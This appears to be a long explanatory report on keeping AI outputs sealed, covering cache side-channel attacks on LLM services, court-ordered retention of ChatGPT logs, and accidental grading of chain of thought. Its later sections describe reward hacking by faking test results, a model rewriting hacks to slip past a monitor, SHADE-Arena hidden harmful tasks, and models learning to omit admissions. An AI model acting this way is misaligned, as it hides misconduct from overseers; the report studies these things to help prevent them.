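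The audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model, including OpenAI for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI and Anthropic shared the caches for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku only within each customer's organisation, as they had stated. After Gu and colleagues reported the findings to the providers, at least five made changes.

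A negative result in this audit is weaker evidence than a positive one. The audit found no difference in DeepSeek's reply times, even though DeepSeek says it caches prompts and its replies showed how much text came from the cache.

Separating customers by account works only if each account belongs to one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts when customers connected directly. The separation failed when customers connected through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards many customers' requests under its own account. Groq reported reused text in every test across OpenRouter accounts, and Fireworks' reply times revealed the sharing.

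For OpenAI, only 4.8% of the requests showed reuse. This is below Fahey's threshold for a detection, which was more than half, but the prompts were long and random, so any match between them is hard to explain without sharing. Customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials were properly separated again. The leak could occur without an obvious mistake by OpenRouter or the providers, because each provider treated the gateway as a single customer.

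### Recognising a text and recovering it

In experiments, several research teams have recovered other users' prompts from a shared cache, and Chu and colleagues collected the published results. A method called PromptPeek recovered 95% of whole prompts and 99% of user inputs, using roughly 150 to 300 requests per token. EarlyBird succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token. InputSnatch's success rate ranged from 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law.

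In 2024, Gu and colleagues doubted that such attacks were practical against real services. They noted that the EarlyBird experiment ran without network delays, used knowledge of the likely prompts and cleared the cache between measurements. In their own trials, they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token makes the rest of the recovery fail.

Recognising a text is much easier than recovering it. Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on a server running at up to half its capacity and tested whether a given text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. A single attempt was at least 98 percentage points more likely to give the result "cached" when the text was there than when it was not. This is a leak of about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1 on the worst-case measure of Issa and colleagues.

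When a question has only a few possible answers, an attacker might learn the sealed one just by recognizing which the machine has processed. Short answers offer some protection, because the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' timings fell to chance as the matching text became shorter. An oracle that answers in one word would therefore be harder to read this way than one that writes a standard paragraph for each verdict. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the strength of the leak also depends on model size, load and hardware. Gu and colleagues found no clear effect of model size, but they tested this on only one service.

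### What isolation costs

The most direct defence is to give each user a separate cache. In one of Chu and colleagues' tests, this increased the time to the first token by 2–9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8–39% on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with a fully shared cache.

Their own system, SafeKV, isolates only entries that appear sensitive. It keeps every new entry private until a series of filters has checked it for personal information, and makes a shared entry private again if its pattern of use looks suspicious. The table shows how much each approach delayed the first token, compared with full sharing, in a test with long conversations.

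| Model | Separate cache for each user | SafeKV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 235 billion parameters | 50% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 118% | 34% |

SafeKV also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as much text per second as full isolation, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. Observers failed to tell whether a sensitive text was in the cache in more than 94% of attempts on average, so they may have succeeded in up to 6%. *Mirage* (2026) points out that with selective sharing, everyone who uses a flagged text still has to wait for the full calculation.

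A provider could instead share the cache and delay fast replies until they look like slow ones, but Sun and Xiao show that this isn't enough, because the time saved passes to the requests waiting behind. On an idle server, one match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 or 69 milliseconds sooner. To hide the saving well, random delays would have to be roughly ten times as long, which means an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply. Sun and Xiao could also read the ownership labels that *CacheSolidarity* attaches to cached text.

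Sun and Xiao prove that the problem is general. A customer whose service gets faster because of other people's cached text can in principle notice the speedup. Sharing that no customer can notice benefits only the provider, which saves money because its machines do less work. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another.

That recommendation suits an oracle better than selective sharing does. SafeKV's filters look for names, account numbers and other personal details, but a forecast such as "The company will fail by March" contains none, so the filters could mark it as safe to share. The delay from full isolation also matters less for an erased answer, because nobody is waiting to read it. The operator could even turn off reuse between requests.

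### Which copies a wipe would reach

The table lists copies of an erased answer that an ordinary system might hold, and shows whether erasing the oracle program's memory and its sealed file at the end of the episode would remove each one.

| Copy | Would the wipe remove it? |
|---|---|
| GPU local memory and registers | Only if the wipe includes them; another program could have read them first |
| Key-value cache in GPU memory | Yes, if the program overwrites it instead of just marking it free |
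| Key-value cache moved to a solid-state drive | Not reliably, unless the system encrypted it and destroys the key |
| Scattered text in main memory | Partly; 78 of 110 prompt copies survived in the llama.cpp test |
| Memory that the operating system moved to disk, and crash reports | No |
| The grading program's memory, and its cache if it is a language model | No, it needs its own wipe |
| The sealed file | Yes, if the system destroys its encryption key |
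| Logs and backups | No |
| The model's weights, if it has learned from the score | No |

The system should wipe twice, first as soon as the answer is in the sealed file and again after scoring. The episode may not end until three months after the oracle wrote the answer, and other programs could read the copies in working memory within seconds, so a single wipe at the end would come too late.

For the first wipe, restarting the whole machine is better than relying on the program to find the data it left behind. If memory is encrypted and the disk copies are encrypted under a temporary key, a restart that replaces both keys makes even forgotten copies on that machine unreadable. The restart doesn't affect logs or backups that another machine has already received.

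## Logs and retention orders: deleted conversations that were kept

Most of the copies an answer leaves in a machine's memory are unintentional, but logs are kept deliberately. A log can last for years and often contains the full text in readable form, along with the time and account name, so anyone with permission to open it can read the answer without special technical skill.

### The copies a service makes of one answer

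Suppose an ordinary AI service writes the sentence "The treatment works in adults but not in children." The program that handles requests saves the sentence in an application log so that users can reopen old conversations and engineers can trace faults. If a later step crashes, an error-reporting tool may send the engineers a snapshot of whatever the program was handling, including the sentence. Abuse-monitoring software checks the text for forbidden uses, and the company may keep the text for some weeks in case staff need to review it. An outside analytics company may receive a record of the visit. That record should contain only facts such as the reply's length, but a programmer can include the text by mistake. A nightly backup also copies the log, and the backup still contains the sentence if the log entry is deleted the next morning.

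Each copy has a sensible purpose, and a different group of people can open it. Even if an oracle built on such a service had a perfectly sealed answer file, a log written before the file existed could still contain the same words.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users. Old conversations are evidence for the second claim.

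OpenAI normally stores ChatGPT conversations but purges them within 30 days if the user deletes them or closes a "Temporary Chat", according to its objection to the court's later order (OpenAI, 2025). It told the newspaper's lawyers about this in February 2024. In January 2025, the newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything.

The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted chats, and "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". On 13 May, with that question still open, she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. Two days later, OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but said it was already taking the steps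 it could to comply.

The company listed the products affected in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

| Product | Normal practice | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Purge within 30 days of deletion | Covered |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Purge within 30 days of deletion; the customer's administrators decide how long to keep other chats | Exempt |
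| API, ordinary terms | Remove from logs after 30 days | Covered |
| API, zero data retention | Never log the text | Exempt |

The newspapers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete their chats, so a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. Wang refused to reconsider the order, quoting her own example of a user who hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all their searches.

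OpenAI replied that nobody had produced evidence of such behaviour and that the tens of billions of chats it already kept were plenty for a sample. It also argued that full compliance would take a lot of engineering work and would break a promise to people who had confided in ChatGPT about their health, money and relationships. It said the newspapers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims.

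Both sides can use that last figure. It means almost all the people losing their privacy had nothing to do with the dispute. But the remaining 0.006% of ten billion conversations would be 600,000, which is a lot of possible evidence.

OpenAI's objection was stronger for the API. Customers there cannot choose individual logs to delete early, so the theory that infringers would delete the evidence doesn't apply. Wang kept the API under the order anyway. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called the theory about deletions a "permissible inference".

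OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the newspapers had named.

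OpenAI says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it. The order dates from May, and the April data is probably there because chats deleted up to 30 days before the order had not yet been purged. If so, the deletion delay, which engineers added as a safety margin, also determined how far back the order could apply.

### From keeping to handing over

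Preserving logs does not by itself let the other side read them, and the newspapers also wanted to read some. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, puts their first demand at 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million with identifying details removed.

OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample and offered instead to search it for conversations involving the newspapers' work. It argued publicly that the demand would give the newspapers access to millions of conversations unrelated to the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the privacy objection. MLex's *OpenAI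 must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as writing that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

The newspapers describe what followed in their motion for sanctions of 9 July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 for each of the 20 million conversations. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI delivered a less redacted version in January.

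The motion also alleges that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the 13 May order. More than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample, about 5%, had disappeared before delivery, and OpenAI had to replace them. The newspapers say this skewed the sample and want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the newspapers were trying to invade the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI filed its formal opposition on 14 August (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*).

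If the newspapers are right, some users' chats disappeared despite a court order requiring OpenAI to keep them, while OpenAI kept others that users had deleted. A user who deleted a chat that summer cannot find out whether it was kept.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) describe as "recently discovered" in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*. The conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

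The sanctions motion also describes a store of 78 million conversations from which OpenAI had already removed identifying details. OpenAI told the court that these were not a new source of data, because they were copies of conversations logged in the source it had used for the 20 million sample. That may be a good reason not to make the newspapers read them, but the copies are a problem for anyone relying on deletion, because deleting the original conversations may not delete the copies.

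The main case was still undecided on 2 November 2026. Publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle some or all of the claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### An open database at DeepSeek

Logs can also leak without any legal process. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. The database held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys that programs use to authenticate to each other, and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

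Wiz alerted DeepSeek and published its findings on 29 January, after the company had closed off access to the database. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that DeepSeek did this in less than an hour, but that the database was so easy to find that Wiz was probably not the first to do so. Anyone who had copied data before the closure would still have had it.

The OpenAI logs went to a known group of lawyers and experts under access controls, after several court hearings. DeepSeek's logs were available to an unknown number of people, whose purposes are also unknown. For an oracle, a leak like DeepSeek's is worse, even if it is rarer, because the operator can't tell whose behaviour the answers may have changed.

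Encrypting a log before sharing it may not keep its contents secret. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed that encrypted blocks of chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer) in publicly shared session logs could be read. They recovered 182 credentials from 315,320 blocks.

### What zero data retention promises

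Some business customers avoid provider logs by buying "zero data retention". OpenAI says that under its version it never logs these customers' inputs and outputs or retains them as application state, the stored data that lets a service resume a task. The preservation order had no effect on these customers because there were no stored conversations to preserve. Under its other terms, OpenAI promises to delete data within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain" it, and the order of May 2025 required OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted.

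The promise applies only to customers who have an agreement and only to certain parts of the API. It doesn't cover features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files that a model consults later. OpenAI's developer documentation has also made an exception for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for human review. Anthropic's comparable terms have allowed it to keep data where the law requires it or to deal with misuse.

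A zero-retention agreement binds only the provider. A hospital that sends questions to a zero-retention API may save every answer in its own records, and any gateway company that forwards the requests may keep logs too. A rule against logging also doesn't cover copies left in working memory, like those found in llama.cpp.

Not keeping data protects users much better than promising to guard it. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. OpenAI would presumably answer that it stores conversations by default because users want their chat history.

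### A policy of not keeping and a system that cannot keep

Wang's question about "can't" and "would not" also applies to zero retention. In most services, a setting determines whether the software logs the text. The operator can change that setting because a court orders it, a new owner wants the data, or someone makes a mistake, and customers can't tell from the replies whether their text is being logged.

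A court may even require a company to start keeping logs. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 copyright case in California, the operators of the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy did not log what visitors requested. The court held that this information was already stored, however briefly, in the server's working memory, and ordered the operators to begin preserving it. The ruling shows that keeping no logs is not a complete legal defence, but it doesn't show that courts would order a zero-retention AI service to start logging, and Wang did not order one to.

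A system that cannot keep data has to be built so that nobody can turn retention on, or at least so that outsiders would notice if someone did. Designs such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute aim for this. A judge can still order the operator to replace such a system, but that takes longer than changing a setting and is harder to do unnoticed.

Neither version of non-retention suits a counterfactual oracle very well, because the sealed file has to survive until scoring. The operator can aim for zero retention everywhere else, with no application logs, error snapshots or backups of the text. To protect the sealed file itself, the operator has to make the answer unreadable to people.

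### What a court could do to an oracle's stored answers

The operator in the earlier example is storing about 90 erased answers until their outcomes are known. A company that is the subject of one forecast could sue and ask the court for everything the oracle has written about it.

An order to preserve the answers would do limited damage. If the sealed system scores an answer on schedule but then keeps it, the outcome F is already known, and nobody who reads the answer later can change that outcome. Reading the preserved copy could still affect other questions that remain open. The operator would also have to suspend any automatic destruction of encryption keys, because a preserved file can't be used as evidence once its only key is gone.

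An order to hand over answers before their outcomes are known is much worse, because the people most likely to demand a forecast are often those best placed to affect the outcome. If the company's lawyers read that the company will probably fail by March, its directors may raise money or sell assets, and F then depends on what the oracle wrote. Removing names would not help, because the forecast itself is the secret. Sampling would also offer little protection. The newspapers accepted a sample because OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations, but one person could read all 90 answers in a day.

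Delay offers some protection. Seven months passed between the order to preserve ChatGPT logs and the first delivery of the sample. At that pace, all 90 of the three-month forecasts would have resolved before anyone outside the company read them. A ten-year forecast would be exposed for much longer, and courts can move faster in an emergency.

The operator could also cancel the reward for any answer that people read too early. Let D equal 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward becomes

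R = I_E · (1 − D) · S(F, o)

A disclosed answer then counts as a read episode, so the oracle gains nothing from influencing its readers. This works if the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on what the oracle wrote, for example when a court demands every answer, a random sample or all answers to a certain question. The factor (1 − D) then works like the chance of erasure, and the honest answer is still the best one.

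It fails if the court or the operator selects answers by searching their text, as OpenAI proposed to do with the ChatGPT sample. A search exposes fewer people's conversations, but it lets the oracle's wording affect whether the answer counts. Under negative squared error, the highest possible score is zero, which is also the score for a cancelled episode. In the earlier example, where F is equally likely to be 0 or 20, the honest answer scores −100 on average. If adding the word "fraud" got the answer disclosed, the oracle would therefore gain an average of 100 points by adding it. If scores ran from 0 to 1 instead, the oracle would have an incentive to avoid any word that lawyers might search for.

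To cancel the reward, the operator must also know about the disclosure before scoring. A company that receives a court order knows that someone is about to read its files. But DeepSeek learned that its logs were open only when Wiz told it, and an oracle operator in that position would keep scoring the exposed answers as if they were still private.

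## Reward code that saw hidden reasoning

A mistake in an organisation's own training code can break a seal as thoroughly as a court order or an open database. AI companies have a rule that reward code must not read a model's chain of thought, though people and monitoring software may. This resembles the counterfactual oracle's rule, under which the scoring system may read an erased answer but people may not. Both rules require that a text have no effect on something it could easily affect. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally broken the rule about chains of thought.

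### Why developers hide the reasoning from the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, and its score is the reward. An environment consists of the task, the software the model works in and the code that computes the reward.

Suppose a model is asked to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model writes in its chain of thought that the real repair is hard, so it will make the program recognise the tests and print the expected results. If the reward depends only on the tests, this trick earns full marks, but anyone who reads the reasoning will find out about it. If the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts marks for the admission, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning that it cheats. Not mentioning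 it may well be easier to learn, because the rest of the model's behaviour can stay the same.

The developer would then lose a useful warning. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) while a more advanced model was trained on coding tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it had only the model's actions and outputs.

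Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, tests how much feedback helps a model avoid detection. Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, since it does not train models against this monitor. If a reward depended on a model's hidden reasoning, the model would get less informative feedback, only a score, but over far more attempts.

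The break-even rule for a leaking oracle also applies here. Let c be the marks a model loses by leaving a thought unwritten, and g the marks it gains if a grader would have penalised that thought. A long calculation that the model can only do in writing has a large c. A remark about the model's intentions may have a c of almost zero, so even rare exposure favours leaving it out. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a post co-written by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly predicts that such training will mostly change how willing a model is to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write, rather than how well it can think without writing. Those optional thoughts include the admissions a monitor most needs to see.

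### The errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph in December to the system card (the published safety assessment) for Claude Opus 4.5, stating that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a technical error had caused the reward to take the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A disproportionate number of them occurred late in training.

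The risk assessment of 7 April 2026 disclosed a much larger error, in which the reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic said the error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The February account of Opus 4.6 was therefore incomplete, presumably because nobody had found this error yet.

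Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. Anthropic also disclosed that filters that could see the reasoning had screened some transcripts from earlier models before Mythos Preview was trained on them.

The problem continued in later models. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gives the share for Claude Opus 4.7 as 7.8%. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported further technical errors that affected roughly 0.1% of episodes.

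OpenAI found a similar fault when it built an automatic detector and scanned its past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). Some of its graders, which are language models that score episodes, had read the reasoning of the models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this happened in about 1.5% of episodes.

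Neither company has published a full account of how its error arose. Greenblatt speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. He estimates that one person could have noticed the large fault in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of weeks. These are guesses from outside the company, though the arithmetic of sampling supports the estimate of a few hours.

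### The dispute over harm

One commenter on the post argued that the error was sloppy but harmless. A program can check the results of the affected tasks, so the model's reasoning should not matter. For example, if the task is to put the right total in a spreadsheet, the reward code compares one cell with the correct number. Giving that code the reasoning changes nothing, because the code never uses it.

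Someone pointed out in a reply that many graders are language models with written instructions. Those instructions may include parts of the developer's general rules for how the model should behave, and a grader following them would mark the model down for stating an intention to misbehave. Even a grader told only to judge whether the model completed the task might deduct marks if the reasoning included a plan to cheat.

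Anthropic's disclosure supports the reply for at least some of the episodes. The code that had access to the reasoning included preference models "in some cases", and Anthropic accepts that this would have applied some supervision to the chain of thought. A preference model is a neural network that scores whole responses by how good people would consider them, so its score can depend on anything in its input. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 8% involved a preference model, and the harmless explanation could still be right for most of them.

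Tests of the finished models are inconclusive. In SHADE-Arena, a model carries out an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another model monitors it. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Training could have caused this drop by teaching the newer model to write less, but Anthropic offered other possible causes. Opus 4.6 had learned from the written reasoning of earlier models, and it sometimes put reasoning-like text in its replies, where the reward is supposed to apply.

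Later models give some evidence against a large effect. The share of exposed episodes fell from 7.8% for Opus 4.7 to 0.1% for Opus 4.8, yet Anthropic found that the two were about equally good at completing the secret task unnoticed. Both did much worse than Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had almost the same exposure. General ability seems to explain these differences better than exposure. The comparison would be misleading if Opus 4.8 had picked up its habits from the transcripts of exposed models.

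Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. It probably wasn't, because the model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its own text. However, this test can't detect thoughts that the model left out of its reasoning, and omission is the main worry here.

Greenblatt guesses that training pressure does make Anthropic's models show less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause. Greenblatt also observes that Anthropic's risk assessment does not currently depend much on readable reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete and accurate picture.

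### An effect too small to measure

OpenAI tried to measure the influence directly by comparing a grader that could read the reasoning with one that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tracked how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, and this score stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

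Redwood Research accepts that this rules out a large effect on the grader, but not a small one. If two graders without access already disagree in 3% of cases, which the review considers plausible, the comparison cannot detect a further 1% of disagreement due to the reasoning. The next step depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI has not published. The review supposes ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of the run and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, then

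0.015 × 0.01 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1,500,000,000

Training would have included 1.5 billion tokens of episodes in which the reasoning changed the reward. That may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly such pressure damages a model's reasoning. A researcher comparing graders discards a difference smaller than the noise, but such a difference can still affect training. Random errors in the reward tend to cancel over many episodes, while a small penalty that always falls on the same kind of remark adds up.

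The penalty could also apply only in rare cases. In one of the review's scenarios, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalizes only those mentions. This would happen in 15 of every million training episodes, not the 150 that the review calculates. The model could learn to omit the statement its developers would most want to read, while the general monitoring score stayed the same.

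OpenAI had a partial answer to this. In all but one of its experiments with deliberate pressure on the reasoning, more samples were affected than for any released model, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thinks rare admissions might respond at a different speed. Its review concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused, and puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such admissions at perhaps 3%.

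### How many episodes an audit must read

Greenblatt's post suggests a simple check, in which somebody reads 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random samples all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a 100-episode audit would have missed the 8% fault is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For a 0.01% fault, that chance is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. For rare faults, a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty episode takes about 3/p samples, where p is the fraction of episodes with the fault.

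| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 90% | About 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

The true share for the first Opus 4.6 error was below 0.01%, so 30,000 examples is a minimum. At two minutes per example, 100 examples take a little over three hours, while 30,000 take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

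These figures hold only if the reader recognises the fault. A reader who spots it half the time has a 1.7% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 8% of samples after reading 100 of them, which is still acceptable. A reader who doesn't know that the reasoning should be absent will miss it however many samples they read. The post's estimate applies only if someone had explained this to the reader, and the post suggests that miscommunication may have been part of the problem.

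The samples must also come from the whole run. An audit of early episodes would have been even less likely to catch the first Opus 4.6 error, because it occurred mostly late in the run. Before training starts, there may be no representative episodes to sample.

Sampling by environment is more efficient when a fault is confined to particular environments, as the 8% fault was. Suppose a run uses 2,000 environments and one, supplying 0.01% of the episodes, always exposes the reasoning. Reading one episode from each environment is certain to find the fault, and takes 2,000 samples instead of 30,000. This advantage disappears if the environment exposes the reasoning only after certain requests.

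### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

The post also proposes a test that a computer can run on a large scale:

1. Take a finished episode and record its reward.
2. Replace the chain of thought with a different text, leaving the model's actions, its answer and the state of the task exactly as they were.
3. Run the reward code again and compare the two rewards.

This is noninterference testing, with the reasoning as the secret and the reward code as the observer. Let c and c′ be two chains of thought, y everything else in the episode, and R the reward. The requirement is

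R(c, y) = R(c′, y) for all c, c′ and y

The test holds y fixed because reasoning is supposed to affect the reward indirectly, by helping the model produce a better answer. With y fixed, any change in the reward must come from the reward code reading the reasoning.

If the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, one pair of unequal scores proves a fault. Equal scores are weaker evidence, however many pairs are tested, for the same reason that one quiet run of the lamp program proves nothing. For example, a grader that penalises only admissions of cheating will give the same score when one innocent passage replaces another. The replacements therefore need to include text that would probably change a grader's score, such as a stated plan to cheat.

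Graders that are language models may give different scores to the same input, so the test has to distinguish a real change from noise. According to the post, a computer should easily detect a change that is larger than the noise. Small changes are much harder to detect. Redwood Research describes a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If those changes all go in the same direction, the average change is 0.01 points. If repeated scores also vary with a standard deviation of one point, detecting that average change with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 157,000 gradings of each version.

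Testing for access avoids this difficulty. An engineer could put a unique random code in each chain of thought and search for it in everything the reward code receives, much as Ibrahim and colleagues searched a computer's memory for prompts. A single match shows that the reward code received the reasoning, however little it affected the score. This search would miss a summary of the reasoning or a verdict based on it. Comparing rewards could catch either one, so it makes sense to run both tests. One commenter pointed out that software companies already run automatic tests of this general kind before each release, and guessed that Anthropic's engineering and safety staff had not been talking to each other.

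Training can still change the model's reasoning even if the reward function passes both tests. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding certain answers can alter how the model reasons, just as an unread answer can influence later ones through weight updates. Reasoning habits can also pass from older models to newer ones through training data. Anthropic traces such a chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks these indirect routes may well matter more than the accidents.

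### The same mistake in an oracle's reward code

A counterfactual oracle's reward code must give no reward in read episodes. A wiring error would do far more damage here than the same error did in Mythos Preview, because erased episodes are rare. Suppose software erases 1% of answers before anyone reads them, and the error makes the code also score 8% of the read episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, the oracle then learns from 100 that nobody read and 792 that people did, so about 89% of its training comes from answers that could have influenced the outcome.

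In the earlier example of investors reacting to profit forecasts, this has the same effect as a leak probability of 0.89. Ordinary regression would move the oracle's forecast from the correct 10 to about 15.7, even if no erased answer leaked.

The alter-and-compare test would find this fault quickly. An engineer would take some read episodes from every type of question, change the recorded outcome F, and check that the reward stayed at zero. To test the seal, the engineer could plant two different answers to a dummy question, run the scoring system on each, and compare everything except the reward that leaves the system, including the running time, file sizes, log entries and bill. Because the planted answers have made-up outcomes, there is no three-month wait, so the operator could repeat the test after every software update.

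## Sealed allocation lists in clinical trials: people told not to look

Testing the scoring software cannot show whether an oracle's operators will leave the erased answers alone. No public study has measured this, and the best-measured comparison is with clinical trials. In many trials, a list fixes in advance which treatment each new patient will get, and the staff who recruit patients must not find out which treatment is next. Recruiting patients is only an analogy for running an oracle, but researchers have studied for decades how people get round this rule and how much this distorts trial results.

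### Why recruiters must not know the next treatment

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the new treatment, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. Suppose a surgeon knows that the next patient to join will get a new operation. If the next candidate is frail, the surgeon may leave that person out or enrol them a week later. After many such decisions, the patients who get the new operation are healthier, so it looks better than it is, even though the allocation list was random.

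Allocation concealment is the safeguard against this. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, describes it as hiding the sequence until the assignment is irreversible. Blinding is a separate precaution that hides which treatment a patient received. A trial can always conceal the next allocation, even when blinding is impossible, as it is for a surgeon who performs the operation.

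### What doctors admitted

Schulz (1995), in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, collected accounts of broken concealment from more than 20 workshops, each with 20 to 25 young doctors. He and a colleague asked who had worked out an allocation list early or seen someone else do it. After the two promised anonymity, more than half of the participants at every workshop, over 200 people in all, described at least one case. Schulz could not calculate the share of trials affected, because many participants had worked on several trials and he had no count of the total.

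Most of the methods were simple. Staff read lists pinned to a noticeboard, opened unsealed envelopes or saw through thin ones. One doctor had given up trying to decipher a better scheme. She then found a colleague searching the lead investigator's files for the list, was impressed by his diligence and helped him look.

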